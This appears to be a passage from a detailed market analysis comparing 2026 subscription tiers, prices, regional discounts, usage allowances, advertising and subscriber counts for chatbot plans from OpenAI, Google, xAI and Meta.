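The business model makes the United States a natural place to start. Commissions are worth most where people readily place $200 orders online, and expensive computing is easier to pay for where $20 a month is an ordinary price. Meta set its lower price at the familiar $20 and its higher one at the bottom of the usual range for top tiers, without trying to undercut rivals.

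Muse has no paid plan below $20 a month, perhaps because some $20 subscribers would downgrade to it. Meta has less need to take that risk if it can earn commissions from people who never subscribe.

Meta may not discount Muse much in poorer countries, judging by the prices reported for India. Free Press Journal listed a Power plan at ₹1,799 a month and a Max plan at ₹8,999, though Meta has confirmed neither price. These are presumably the $20 and $100 plans, since Max costs five times as much as Power. Both prices are about 90 rupees per dollar of the American price, so Indians would get almost no discount, much as with Meta One Premium.

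## OpenAI: ChatGPT Go, Plus and Pro

The nearest rival to Meta One Core is ChatGPT Go, OpenAI's low tier, which costs $8 a month in the United States. OpenAI began selling it there four months before Meta announced its plans, and Meta set both of its prices one cent below OpenAI's. Some reports instead compared Meta's $7.99 plan with ChatGPT Plus, which costs $20. The Next Web's *Meta is charging for its AI chatbot for the first time* described Meta's plans as "half the price of ChatGPT Plus" and wrongly said that OpenAI had nothing at the $7.99 level.

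### From India to the United States

OpenAI launched Go only in India in August 2025, at 399 rupees a month (about $4.50), according to BGR's *The ChatGPT Subscription That Costs Less Than $5/Month Expands To More Markets*. Until then, the cheapest paid plan for individuals in India was Plus, at 1,999 rupees. OpenAI brought Go to Indonesia in September at 75,000 rupiah, also about $4.50, according to Marketing-Interactive's *OpenAI expands affordable ChatGPT Go plan to Indonesia*.

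When Nick Turley announced the Indonesian launch, he said ChatGPT's total subscribers in India had more than doubled in Go's first month. ParityDeals' *How OpenAI doubled subscribers by rethinking price* quotes his post and treats the result as a triumph, but twice the subscribers doesn't mean twice the revenue. If 100 Indians were paying for Plus and another 100 joined on Go, revenue would rise by only 20%, because Go costs a fifth as much. If 25 of the original 100 then switched to Go, the gain would disappear. Turley didn't mention how many people switched.

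In October OpenAI extended Go to 16 more Asian countries, including Pakistan, Vietnam and the Philippines. By 16 January 2026 Go was available in 170 countries besides India, and that day OpenAI launched it in the United States and everywhere else ChatGPT was available. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go, now available worldwide* (2026) called Go the company's fastest-growing plan. Meta later also tested abroad before selling in the United States.

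OpenAI also offered a free year of Go to people in India who signed up from 4 November 2025. It has since replaced the promotion's help page with a general description of Go, so the offer has probably closed. It is unclear how many of these users will start paying, because the earliest free years ended only in November 2026.

### Local prices

OpenAI discounts Go heavily in India but not its other plans. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Rolls Out India Pricing; UPI Payments Now Accepted* gives the prices in rupees:

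| | US price | Indian price | Rupees per US dollar of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | $8 | ₹399 | 50 |
| Plus | $20 | ₹1,999 | 100 |
| Pro | $200 | ₹19,900 | 100 |

At 90 rupees to the dollar, Indians pay about 45% less than Americans for Go and 11% more for Plus. Croma's *OpenAI brings ChatGPT local pricing to India with subscription plans in rupees* reports that the Indian price of Plus includes sales tax, so the real difference is small.

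Meta's Indian prices follow the same pattern, with a discount on Core and none on Premium, but OpenAI discounts its low tier more. Core costs a cent less than Go in the United States but 38% more in India, where Core is ₹549 and Go is ₹399.

Plus costs two and a half times as much as Go in the United States and five times as much in India. Indian subscribers therefore have more reason than Americans to switch from Plus to Go, and less reason to upgrade from Go to Plus. OpenAI may accept this because Go uses a less capable model than Plus. That model is presumably cheaper to run, so a deep discount on Go is less likely to lose money on heavy users.

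Elsewhere in Asia, Go cost about $5 in countries where OpenAI didn't yet bill in local currency, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT Go plan to 16 new Asian countries* (2025). By November 2026, customers could pay on OpenAI's website in more than 60 currencies, including Singapore's but not Guatemala's or Bolivia's. OpenAI warned that local prices might differ from the converted US price. It has also added local payment methods, such as UPI in India and Pix in Brazil, which help people without a credit card.

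### What Go adds to the free tier

In January 2026, Go offered ten times as many messages, file uploads and images as the free tier, with unlimited use of GPT-5.2 Instant, a model that answers quickly without long reasoning. The Plus plan allowed more use of the reasoning model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, and of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent.

Go also had a larger context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, than the free tier. Willison (2026), in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*, found that OpenAI listed 16,000 tokens for free users, 32,000 for both Go and Plus, and 128,000 for Pro. In its announcement, OpenAI described Plus as having more context than Go, which doesn't quite match those figures.

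Free users now get what was Go's main attraction in January. In June, OpenAI's *Pricing* still listed limited messages for free users. By November, according to OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Go?*, free and Go users both had unlimited everyday text chats. Go subscribers now pay for more images, file uploads and data analysis, and for a longer memory of past conversations. OpenAI gives no numbers for these allowances, just as Meta gives none for Core.

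Advertising may explain why OpenAI could afford to make text chat unlimited. Extra messages from free users used to only cost OpenAI money, but now each one is another chance to show an ad. Free users can turn ads off, but they get fewer messages if they do.

Go's biggest limitation is the model. Since October, free and Go users have chatted with GPT-6 Luna, while Plus and Pro subscribers get the more capable GPT-6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. Go users can still ask for longer reasoning, but only from a Luna model. In September OpenAI also moved Go's voice conversations to a smaller model, with a limit of three hours a day. Toolradar's *ChatGPT Pricing 2026* (2026) called the split between models "the real product now" and found Go still at $8 that month.

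Core and Go have therefore become rather similar. Meta and OpenAI both offer ordinary text chat for free, and both low tiers include more image generation. Go is better for people who work with documents and spreadsheets, while Core adds video and the three app plans.

### Plus and the three Pro plans

At the end of November 2026, OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* listed three Pro plans, at $100, $200 and $500 a month. Together with the free tier, Go and Plus, they give ChatGPT six versions for individuals:

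| Plan | US price per month | Main additions to the plan above | Ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | | Yes |
| Go | $8 | More images, uploads and data analysis; longer memory | Yes |
| Plus | $20 | GPT-6 Sol; more Codex and research reports | No |
| Pro 100 | $100 | Larger allowances; a reasoning option that uses GPT-6 Astra | No |
| Pro 200 | $200 | Larger allowances; one model at very high speed in Codex | No |
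| Pro 500 | $500 | The largest allowance; Astra at very high speed | No |

Plus has cost $20 since 2023, but OpenAI now aims it at different people. In January, OpenAI recommended Plus for work that needs deeper reasoning, and the next plan up cost $200. OpenAI introduced a $100 plan in April, according to Fritz AI's *ChatGPT Pricing in 2026* (2026). By about June, OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Pro?* described Plus as "For lighter use", and heavy users could move to the $100 plan.

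OpenAI has had trouble deciding how much usage to include in Pro. In June it offered 5 or 20 times more usage, presumably 5 times the Plus allowance for $100 and 20 times for $200. On that reading, the $100 plan cost the same per unit of usage as Plus, and the $200 plan cost half as much.

OpenAI later stopped selling the $200 plan to new customers. On 29 September, when it launched Pro 500, it brought the plan back with a smaller allowance for Codex and for ChatGPT Work, a mode for longer office tasks. Existing subscribers were to lose their larger allowance a month later. OpenAI said the reduction reflected its "increasingly efficient models".

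On 29 October OpenAI cancelled the cut and doubled the smaller allowance to match the old one, so the cut would have halved the allowance. If the June multiples still applied, the $200 plan would have dropped from 20 times the usage of Plus to 10 times, for 10 times the price, removing its quantity discount. OpenAI also doubled the allowance of the $100 plan and left Plus unchanged. On the same assumption, both plans now cost half as much per unit of usage as Plus.

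Pro 500 is mainly for people who will pay for speed. Its fastest setting, Ultrafast, uses the allowance at eight times the standard rate with GPT-6 Astra. At launch, OpenAI sold the plan only on its website, perhaps because Apple's standard first-year fee on a $500 subscription would be $150 a month.

Pro subscribers were also the first individuals to get dots, OpenAI's always-on agents. Each dot has its own cloud computer. Meta's Muse, which is free, similarly gives each user one. OpenAI began extending dots to Plus subscribers worldwide on 2 December, which gives people another reason to choose Plus over Go.

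### Ads on a paid plan

When OpenAI launched Go in the United States in January, it announced that it would test ads on Go and the free tier. The test began there on 9 February. A labelled ad, chosen partly by the topic of the conversation, may appear below an answer. OpenAI says ads don't influence the answers and advertisers can't see the chats. It doesn't show ads to users it believes are under 18, or next to conversations about health or politics.

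Go subscribers in countries with ads see them even though they pay for the service. Free users can avoid ads by accepting fewer messages and losing some tools, such as image generation, but OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* explains that Go subscribers don't have this option. To avoid ads, they can pay another $12 a month for Plus, or go back to the free tier and accept those limits. Temporary chats also have no ads, but they don't use ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and longer memory is one of the things Go subscribers pay for.

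OpenAI says ads help it keep Go cheap. They also help it charge $20 for Plus, because more people would find Go good enough if it had no ads. A usage cap on Go would also do this, but it wouldn't bring in ad revenue. Putting ads on Plus would annoy subscribers and take away one of their reasons for paying more. OpenAI may still do so one day. According to DeepLearning.AI's *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, it promised always to keep an ad-free plan but did not rule out ads on other paid tiers.

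OpenAI said in March that it would extend its ad test to Canada, Australia and New Zealand. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), by 11 August it had also launched ads in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, and it planned to add more countries before the end of the year. India wasn't among the countries it had named by then, so Indian Go subscribers were apparently paying about half the American price without seeing ads.

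### OpenAI's plan to shrink Plus

At the start of 2026, OpenAI expected most Plus subscribers to leave the plan, many of them for Go. According to internal projections obtained by The Information, it forecast that Go would grow about 36-fold during the year to 112 million subscribers, while Plus would fall by 80% to about 9 million. It also expected Pro to double but remain below 1% of the total.

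These figures imply that OpenAI began the year with about 3 million Go subscribers and 45 million on Plus. At American prices, the two plans would then bring in:

| | Subscribers at start of 2026 | Monthly revenue | Forecast subscribers | Monthly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 3 million | $25 million | 112 million | $896 million |
| Plus | 45 million | $900 million | 9 million | $180 million |
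| Total | 48 million | $925 million | 121 million | $1,076 million |

The number of subscribers would rise two and a half times, but revenue would rise by only 16%. The revenue estimate is optimistic because Go is cheaper in many countries. If every Go subscriber paid $5, revenue from the two plans would fall by about a fifth.

The forecast therefore makes sense only with advertising. The Information reports that OpenAI hoped to earn more by showing ads to a larger audience than by relying on Plus. When a US subscriber switches from Plus to Go, OpenAI loses $12 a month in fees, which it has to recover from ads and the lower cost of serving a Go subscriber.

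### How many people pay

Search Engine Land reported that in February 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, over 50 million consumer subscribers and more than 9 million paying business users. By the end of September, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put weekly users at 1.2 billion. On 2 December the company announced that more than 100 million people were paying.

*ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paid Plans* (Kowalski, 2026) points out that the new total includes business plans, while February's 50 million didn't, so the number of consumer subscribers has not necessarily doubled since then. Adding February's business users gives a starting point of about 59 million, which makes the like-for-like increase closer to 70%.

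Faisal (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* that OpenAI hasn't said how its 100 million paying subscribers divide between individuals and businesses. About 91 million are consumers if the number of business users has stayed at 9 million, or about 82 million if it has doubled. Roughly 7% to 8% of weekly users would then be paying consumers, up from between 5% and 6% in February. It is also unclear whether OpenAI counts people in India who are on a free year as subscribers.

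Both estimates are well below the 122 million consumer subscribers that OpenAI had forecast for 2026. "More than 100 million" sets no upper limit, but OpenAI would probably have said so if it had reached 120 million. It has not published a current split between Go, Plus and Pro, so outsiders cannot check whether Plus has shrunk as expected.

The Next Web's May 2026 article about Meta used a badly outdated figure of around 15 million paying ChatGPT subscribers. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* cites a reported 35 million Plus and Pro subscribers in October 2025, and OpenAI had announced more than 50 million three months before The Next Web's article.

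Revenue from consumers is harder to establish. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* puts OpenAI's total revenue for 2025 at $20 billion, including revenue from businesses and developers. The Information reports that most of OpenAI's revenue over the past three years came from $20 subscriptions. This is plausible because 45 million Plus subscribers would pay $10.8 billion a year at the American price. If OpenAI has 90 million consumer subscribers in late 2026, they would pay from $450 million a month if all were on Go at $5 to $1.8 billion a month if all were on Plus.

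## Google: AI Plus, AI Pro and AI Ultra

Google's low tier, AI Plus, costs $4.99 a month in the United States, less than either ChatGPT Go or Meta One Core, and includes 400 GB of online storage. Google sells it through Google One, a subscription launched in 2018 that for years was mainly a way to buy more storage for email, photos and files. Many people were already paying Google a few dollars a month for storage before it sold any AI plan, so switching to AI Plus adds less than $4.99 to their monthly bill.

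### The plans in December 2026

The prices and plan contents below come from Google's *Get more out of Gemini* and the comparison table on Google's subscription site, both as of early December.

| | Free | AI Plus | AI Pro | AI Ultra 5x | AI Ultra 20x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US price per month | $0 | $4.99 | $19.99 | $99.99 | $199.99 |
| Best model in the Gemini app | Chosen automatically | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Gemini 4 Neon | Gemini 4 Carbon | Gemini 4 Carbon |
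| Usage allowance (free tier = 1) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 20 | 80 |
| Price divided by allowance | | $2.50 | $5.00 | $5.00 | $2.50 |
| Credits for Flow, a film-making tool | 100 a month plus 50 a day | 200 a month | 1,000 a month | 10,000 a month | 25,000 a month |
| Storage | 15 GB | 400 GB | 5 TB | 20 TB | 30 TB |
| YouTube plan included | | | Premium Lite | Premium family | Premium family |

Google also sells a version of AI Plus with 2 TB of storage, which cost $9.99 in June.

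Pro costs four times as much as Plus but includes only twice the usage, so the main AI-related reason to upgrade is the better model. Pro subscribers can also use Carbon, the top model, in Google Search's AI mode, but not in the Gemini app. The cheapest and most expensive plans cost the same per unit of usage.

Since May 2026, Google has measured usage by how much computing each request takes, so difficult prompts, long conversations and demanding features use up more of the allowance. The allowance refills every five hours until the subscriber reaches a weekly limit, and subscribers who run out can buy extra credits. Google previously limited the number of prompts per day, and a one-line question counted the same as a long research task.

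All users can create and edit images, but making videos in the Gemini app requires a paid plan. A free user who collected 50 Flow credits every day would have 1,600 after a 30-day month, eight times what Google lists for Plus. Perhaps paying subscribers get the daily credits too and the table omits them. Free users may also be able to do less with their credits, since Google mentions Omni Flash, its video model, only in the paid plans.

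All the paid plans include Gemini in Gmail, but Google mentions Docs, its word processor, only for Pro and above. According to Google's *More magic in your AI plan*, from late May, Plus subscribers could have Gemini proofread their emails, while Pro subscribers could also use it in Docs and Sheets and, in the United States, ask questions about their inbox. Someone who wants help writing long documents therefore needs the $19.99 Pro plan or has to copy text in and out of the chatbot.

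### From Indonesia to the United States

Google first sold AI Plus in Indonesia, in early September 2025, for 75,000 rupiah a month (about $4.50). ICAI's *Google Unveils "AI Plus" Subscription* reports that new subscribers paid half price for six months. OpenAI brought Go to Indonesia that month, also for 75,000 rupiah. Google's Indian price, 399 rupees according to Digital Today, also matches OpenAI's.

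About a month after the Indonesian launch, Google was selling AI Plus in more than 70 markets. Thurrott's *Google’s Low-Cost AI Plus Plan Launches in 35 New Countries* reported that the plan reached the United States and 34 other countries and territories on 27 January 2026. The American price was $7.99, with the first two months at $3.99. OpenAI had launched Go there at $8 11 days earlier. The two companies' prices are nearly identical in three currencies, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. OpenAI set its price first in India and the United States.

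Google discounts AI Pro in India much less than AI Plus. OpenAI and Meta also give smaller Indian discounts on their standard tiers than on their cheaper ones. ICAI put the Indian price of Pro at about 1,950 rupees in September 2025, or 98 rupees for each dollar of the US price. Meta later priced Meta One Premium at 1,950 rupees.

### A lower price, then a weaker model

Google changed its plans repeatedly in 2026:

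| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 27 January | AI Plus reaches the US at $7.99 with 200 GB; subscribers to the $9.99 storage plan get its benefits free |
| April | AI Pro goes from 2 TB to 5 TB at the same price |
| May | A $99.99 Ultra plan appears; the top plan falls from $249.99 to $199.99; Pro gains YouTube Premium Lite |
| 8 June | AI Plus falls to $4.99 and doubles to 400 GB |
| August | Prices rise in Turkey |
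| 13 November | Google's date for removing its Pro models from AI Plus |

In June, Google cut the price of AI Plus by 38% to $4.99 (Li, 2026, *Google AI Plus gets price drop to $4.99 and storage bump*), less than five months after the plan went on sale in the United States. The cut came 12 days after Meta announced a plan at $7.99, though Google may well have decided on it earlier. Google has an advantage in a price war because Android users can pay through its own app store, where no other company takes a share. On an iPhone, Apple's standard first-year fee would leave Google $3.49.

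Not every country got the same reduction. Gizchina's *Google AI Plus Is Now $4.99 a Month* listed the Indian price in June as about 400 rupees, almost the same as in January. At 90 rupees to the dollar, Indians had been paying about 45% less than Americans and now paid about 11% less.

Google raised its prices in Turkey by up to about 75% in August, as Oruçoğlu (2026) reported in *Google abonelik ücretlerini artırdı*. AI Plus rose to 359.99 lira a month and Ultra to 3,479.99. The Plus price is probably for the 2 TB version, because it would then be about 35 lira per dollar of the American price, the same as for Ultra. If it were for the 400 GB version, it would be 72 lira per dollar.

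When AI Plus reached the United States, it included Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had previously reserved for more expensive plans. Gizchina noted in June that the price cut removed no features and that the plan still included the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro. In October, however, Google emailed subscribers to say that they would lose its Pro models on 13 November, as Sharma (2026) reported in *Google is now emailing Gemini subscribers about a change*. They kept the faster, lighter Flash models but had to pay four times as much to keep the Pro models.

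The removal makes commercial sense after the price cut. When Plus cost $7.99, a Pro subscriber could save $12 a month by downgrading, and the cut to $4.99 raised that saving to $15. Keeping the better models for Pro, much as OpenAI does with ChatGPT Plus, discourages downgrading.

In return, Plus subscribers gained a feature that lets Gemini carry out tasks in the Chrome browser, such as comparing hotel and flight prices for different dates. In May, only Pro and Ultra subscribers in the United States had this feature. By December, Google listed it for Plus as well, in the United States and India.

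### What the AI costs someone who already buys storage

Google still sells 100 GB and 200 GB of storage without AI. The *Google One* listing in Apple's App Store gave their prices as $1.99 and $2.99 a month in a version from before June, and 9to5Google's *Google One might be my most valuable tech subscription* gave the same prices in round figures that month. If they haven't changed since, the AI in Google's low tier costs different buyers very different amounts:

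| Storage the buyer would pay for anyway | Price of that storage | Cheapest AI plan with enough room | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $4.99 | $4.99 |
| 100 GB | $1.99 | $4.99 | $3.00 |
| 200 GB | $2.99 | $4.99 | $2.00 |
| 2 TB | $9.99 | $9.99 | $0 |

Before the June cut, AI Plus cost $5.00 more than the 200 GB storage plan and included the same amount of storage, so the extra money bought only AI features. The difference is now $2.00, which buys the AI features and another 200 GB.

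A buyer who can use the extra storage pays even less for the AI, between nothing and $1.22 a month depending on how the storage is valued. Google charged $1.00 more for 200 GB than for 100 GB. At that rate, another 200 GB would cost $2.00, leaving nothing for the AI. The step from 200 GB to 2 TB was cheaper per gigabyte, at $7.00 for 1,800 GB. At that rate, another 200 GB would cost about 78 cents, leaving $1.22 for the AI.

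Google no longer lists a 2 TB plan without AI. Its storage-only 2 TB plan cost $9.99 for years. In January Google gave that plan's subscribers the AI Plus benefits at no extra charge, and in June it renamed the plan AI Plus. A family that wants 2 TB just to back up its photos now has to subscribe to an AI plan, much as someone who wants both Instagram Plus and Facebook Plus ends up with Meta One Core.

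AI Pro costs $10 more than the 2 TB version of Plus. It includes the standard plan of Google Home Premium, a service for home cameras and speakers that Google valued at $10 a month in May. A household already paying for that service and for 2 TB of storage could switch to Pro for about the same total and get the better model, 3 TB more storage and YouTube Premium Lite, which removes most video ads.

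Ben Schoon of 9to5Google estimated that Pro's parts, including a health subscription, would cost around $38 a month if bought separately. He called it his most valuable subscription and said this was "certainly not thanks to Gemini". The $38 comparison applies only to people who would otherwise buy all those parts. Someone who wants only the chatbot still pays $19.99 a month, the same as for Meta One Premium and a cent less than for ChatGPT Plus.

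A Google One subscriber can also share a plan with up to five family members at no extra cost, and on AI Pro those members get the AI features too. Pro costs $3.33 a month per person when six people split it.

### Free months with a phone or a student account

Google offered buyers of its Pixel 10 Pro phones a free year of AI Pro between 20 August 2025 and 31 October 2026 in 32 countries and territories, including the United States, India and Singapore. A year of Pro costs $239.88 when paid monthly. A free trial started on the last day of the offer would run until the autumn of 2027.

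Google offered American college students 15 free months of the plan now called AI Pro in the first half of 2025, according to 9to5Google's *Google One*. It had previously offered them half price. A student who then paid full price for nine months would have spent about $180 over two years, or $7.50 a month. That average for a standard tier is lower than the monthly price of ChatGPT Go.

Offers like these make the list price a poor guide to what subscribers pay. If 30% of Pro subscribers were in a free period (a hypothetical share), average revenue per user on the plan would be $13.99 instead of $19.99, though the list price had not changed.

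A free trial that includes storage is also harder to leave than a trial of a chatbot alone. The Pixel offer came with 2 TB, so a phone owner might have 500 GB of photos and videos stored when the free year ends. The 400 GB AI Plus plan would be too small, so the owner would have to delete or move files, pay $19.99 for Pro, or pay for the 2 TB version of Plus. Someone who never opened Gemini could end up paying for an AI plan this way.

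### How many people pay

Alphabet, Google's parent company, published two large user figures with its third-quarter results on 28 October 2026, but neither is a count of people who pay for AI. Keys (2026) reported in *YouTube ad revenue grows, but slows, during Alphabet's Q3* that YouTube Music and YouTube Premium had passed 150 million subscribers, including free trials. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) reported that Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had announced 1 billion users for the Gemini app. Most of them may well use it for free.

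The closest figure to a count of AI subscribers is an older one, from 2025. Google One then had 150 million subscribers, 50% more than in February 2024. (The YouTube figure is the same by coincidence.) That total included everyone paying a dollar or two for storage, and "millions" had the AI plan, then called AI Premium. If "millions" meant 5 million, about 3% of Google One subscribers had the AI plan.

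A newer count of AI subscribers would be hard to compare with the old one, because Google has since moved its 2 TB customers onto an AI plan. If one in five of the 150 million had the 2 TB plan (another invented share), Google would have gained 30 million AI subscribers without any of them paying more.

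## xAI: SuperGrok and the X subscriptions

Since 12 October 2026, new customers have paid for Grok through a bundle called The X Subscription. It combines the chatbot with paid features on X (formerly Twitter) and with Cursor, a code editor with AI agents. Before that, people who wanted more access to Grok could buy SuperGrok from xAI or subscribe to X Premium. Existing subscribers can keep those plans.

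Elon Musk's xAI absorbed X in March 2025, and SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026. The companies merged their subscriptions later. SpaceX now calls the AI unit SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI (Smith, 2026, *One Bill for Grok, Cursor, and X*), but xAI is still the more familiar name.

### The plans in late 2026

The monthly prices and usage multiples below come from xAI's price page. The yearly prices and some details come from *Grok Pricing 2026* (Leviim, 2026), a guide by a company that sells an add-on for Grok. The guide listed the same monthly prices on 25 October.

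| | Free | Plus | Premium | Super | Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US price per month | $0 | $8 | $30 | $100 | $200 |
| Price per month if paid yearly | | $6.67 | $25.00 | $83.33 | $166.67 |
| Usage allowance (Plus = 1) | Limited | 1 | 4 | 15 | 50 |
| Monthly price divided by allowance | | $8.00 | $7.50 | $6.67 | $4.00 |
| Main AI additions | | More chat and images | Latest models, video, Grok Bot | 1080p video, priority at busy times | Most powerful chat models |
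| Features on X | Standard | Checkmark, fewer ads | Almost no ads, higher placement for replies | Same | Same |

xAI's agent, Grok Bot, draws on the same weekly allowance as chat, voice, images and Cursor, so a long coding job can leave a subscriber short of chat later in the week. Subscribers who run out can wait for the weekly refill or buy top-ups, which cost more per action than the included usage. Leviim notes that they can also keep using chat and voice within the free tier's limits.

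Plus and Premium cost almost the same per unit of usage, so the main reasons to pay $30 are video, the better models, the agent and a nearly ad-free X. Ultra has the large discount per unit, since it costs twice as much as Super and includes more than three times the usage. xAI publishes these multiples but not the size of any allowance, so buyers can't compare Plus with ChatGPT Go or Meta One Core on usage.

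### Two routes to the same chatbot

At first, people could use Grok only through X, according to Tech.co's *What Is Grok AI and How Much Does it Cost?*. xAI later sold it directly as well, and by the summer of 2026 the two sets of plans looked like this:

| Bought through X | Bought directly from xAI |
|---|---|
| Basic, $3 | |
| Premium, $8: checkmark, fewer ads, more Grok | SuperGrok Lite, $10: short videos, longer chats |
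| Premium+, $40: almost no ads, SuperGrok | SuperGrok, $30 |
| | SuperGrok Plus, $100 |
| | SuperGrok Heavy, $300 |

Among the cheaper plans, X Premium cost $2 less than SuperGrok Lite and came with a checkmark on X. Lite offered more Grok features and was designed for making images and video clips.

The choice between SuperGrok at $30 and Premium+ at $40 has changed. In February 2025, Neowin reported that Premium+ subscribers got Grok 3 but had to buy SuperGrok separately for reasoning, deep searches and unlimited images. By about June 2026, Premium+ included SuperGrok, according to eesel AI's *xAI pricing explained*. Premium+ was then the better choice for anyone willing to pay at least $10 a month for an almost ad-free X.

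SuperGrok Heavy, the $300 plan, was the first to start becoming a bundle. In August, Cursor staff confirmed in a forum thread, *Free Cursor Ultra with Grok*, that it included Cursor's Ultra plan for as long as the subscription lasted, rather than for one month as originally offered. Also in August, xAI opened Grok Bot to subscribers on several of Cursor's plans, according to Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs* (2026).

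Most new customers pay no more under the merged plans than they would have before. Those who want only the chatbot still pay $30, and the X features start only if they connect a personal X account. Those who want X without ads save $10. But people who would have bought Lite for its videos must now pay three times as much for the cheapest plan that includes video. The new line-up also has no plan at the old $3 price of X's Basic plan.

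Subscribers who switch from an older plan get a refund for the unused time, but they can't switch back.

### What the bundle saves

SpaceXSI's *Introducing The X Subscription* (2026) lists the contents of the $30 Premium plan as "previously $90/month combined". SuperGrok accounts for $30 of that and X Premium+ for $40, which leaves $20 for Cursor Pro. But if Premium+ already included SuperGrok, a subscriber could have had all three for $60. A programmer with no interest in X would have paid $50 for SuperGrok and Cursor Pro, and someone who only wanted the chatbot would have paid $30 for SuperGrok, the same as the Premium plan.

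Smith thinks SpaceX wants to be the "single line item" for a customer's coding tool, chatbot and social network. The products suit a bundle because customers may value different parts of it, such as the code editor for programmers and the checkmark for frequent posters.

The single allowance also keeps the bundle affordable for SpaceX, because a subscriber who uses both Grok and Cursor draws on one allowance instead of two. The checkmark costs almost nothing. SpaceXSI promises at least twice as much coding with its own models as the comparable Cursor plan gave, but subscribers who use another company's models in Cursor pay for them separately, at developer prices.

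This is the closest parallel to Meta One, which sells AI together with extras for Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp. Sacra's *Grok Integration Fueled xAI Revenue* argues that owning X makes xAI more like Meta than like OpenAI, because it can offer its chatbot to people already using a social network. Both companies will also count some people as AI subscribers who mainly wanted something else. Plus costs $8, the same as X Premium did, so a person who only wants a checkmark now also gets a share of Cursor. Meta still sells its app plans separately, so its buyers can work out what they are paying for the AI, while new Grok customers can't.

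Unlike Meta, xAI removes most ads from its more expensive plans, and X loses much less revenue per user by doing this than Meta would. X sold $1.8 billion of advertising in 2025, according to Social Media Today, and had about 550 million monthly users in March 2026. That is about 27 cents a month per user, compared with roughly $5.10 for each of Meta's daily users. The gap would be smaller if both companies counted users in the same way, and people who pay for X would probably see more ads than most users if the ads weren't removed. Even so, the lost advertising revenue is probably small compared with the price of a $30 subscription.

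### Why $30 instead of $20

SuperGrok cost 50% more than ChatGPT Plus, and Premium has kept the same price. SpaceXSI gives no reason for charging more than the usual $20. In its October announcement, the company compares the new plans only with its old ones.

X cited the removal of ads and new features, including Grok, when it made an earlier increase to the price of Premium+, from $16 to $22 around the end of 2024, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just raised the price of X Premium Plus*. The next rise, to $40, followed the release of Grok 3 in February 2025. X has therefore used Grok to justify charging its users more, but this doesn't explain why the direct plan cost $30.

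One possible explanation is that a $20 SuperGrok would have made Premium+ harder to sell at $40. Another is that X's $8 plan already served casual users, so xAI could aim SuperGrok at people willing to pay more. No direct evidence supports either explanation.

xAI responded to the gap with a cheaper plan instead of a price cut. It began testing SuperGrok Lite with selected users in March 2026, as Business Today (2026) reported. PiunikaWeb (2026) saw it as an attempt to bring in casual users who had found SuperGrok too expensive. It lasted about half a year before the merged plans replaced it.

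xAI's most expensive plan used to be SuperGrok Heavy, at $300 a month. Tom's Guide's *Grok 4 just revealed a $300 a month plan* concluded that only a tiny minority would get the full benefit. The most expensive plan is now Ultra, which costs $200 a month, the same as the middle one of OpenAI's three Pro plans.

### Video moves behind the $30 plan

Around June 2026, eesel AI listed video of up to 15 seconds as a feature of free Grok. According to Leviim, neither the free tier nor Plus included video by 25 October, though both still allowed images. Google includes video in a $4.99 plan and Meta in a $7.99 plan.

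SpaceXSI doesn't explain the change on its price page or in the October announcement, but cost is a likely reason. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a pre-IPO filing, reports that Grok's image and video system produced about 10 billion images and more than 2 billion videos a month in early 2026. If paying X and Grok subscribers had made all the videos, they would have averaged more than 300 each a month, so free users probably made a large share.

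xAI's cheapest developer prices in October were 2 cents for an image and 2 cents for a second of video. If every video had lasted six seconds, a month's output would have cost $440 million at those prices. SuperGrok's subscribers, at $30 each, would have paid $57 million. xAI's own costs are surely well below its list prices, but they would have to be about an eighth of them before SuperGrok alone could cover the bill.

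SpaceX can also rent its chips to other companies. Social Media Today reports that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude chatbot, agreed to pay $15 billion a year for access to SpaceX's data centres. Cory Johnson, a market strategist quoted in Michigan Public's *SpaceX's revenue rises as its once-soaring stock price drifts back to Earth* (2026), said SpaceX has this spare capacity because Grok has not impressed. When SpaceX uses chip time to make free videos, it gives up the rent it could have charged for that time.

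Subscribers pay for the most expensive video at the top of the range. Developers pay $3.75 for a 15-second clip at 1080p, so Super's $100 price would buy 26 clips at the developer rate.

### Local prices and introductory offers

xAI lists its prices in US dollars, before tax, and some customers see a local price at checkout. Evidence of discounts in poorer countries is thin. When Business Today covered SuperGrok Lite in March, xAI had not announced an Indian price.

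An older example is Canada, where Premium+ rose from 29 to 56 Canadian dollars a month in February 2025, according to Tech.co's *Elon Musk Hikes X Premium+ Plan Following Grok 3 Release*. The price went from 1.32 to 1.40 Canadian dollars for each US dollar Americans paid. The new ratio was close to the exchange rate, so the increase removed most of a small Canadian discount.

xAI's introductory offers have been smaller than Google's free year with a phone. In October, Leviim found Premium, Super and Ultra at half price for the first month, which brought Premium down to $15. In August, xAI offered a free trial of Grok Bot that combined a usage credit with a seven-day window, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Help* (2026).

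### How many people pay

SpaceX's filings give a clearer count of subscribers than Meta or Google has published. In May 2026, Social Media Today reported from the first version of the filings that about 6.3 million people were paying, about 4.4 million for X Premium or Premium+ and 1.9 million for a SuperGrok plan.

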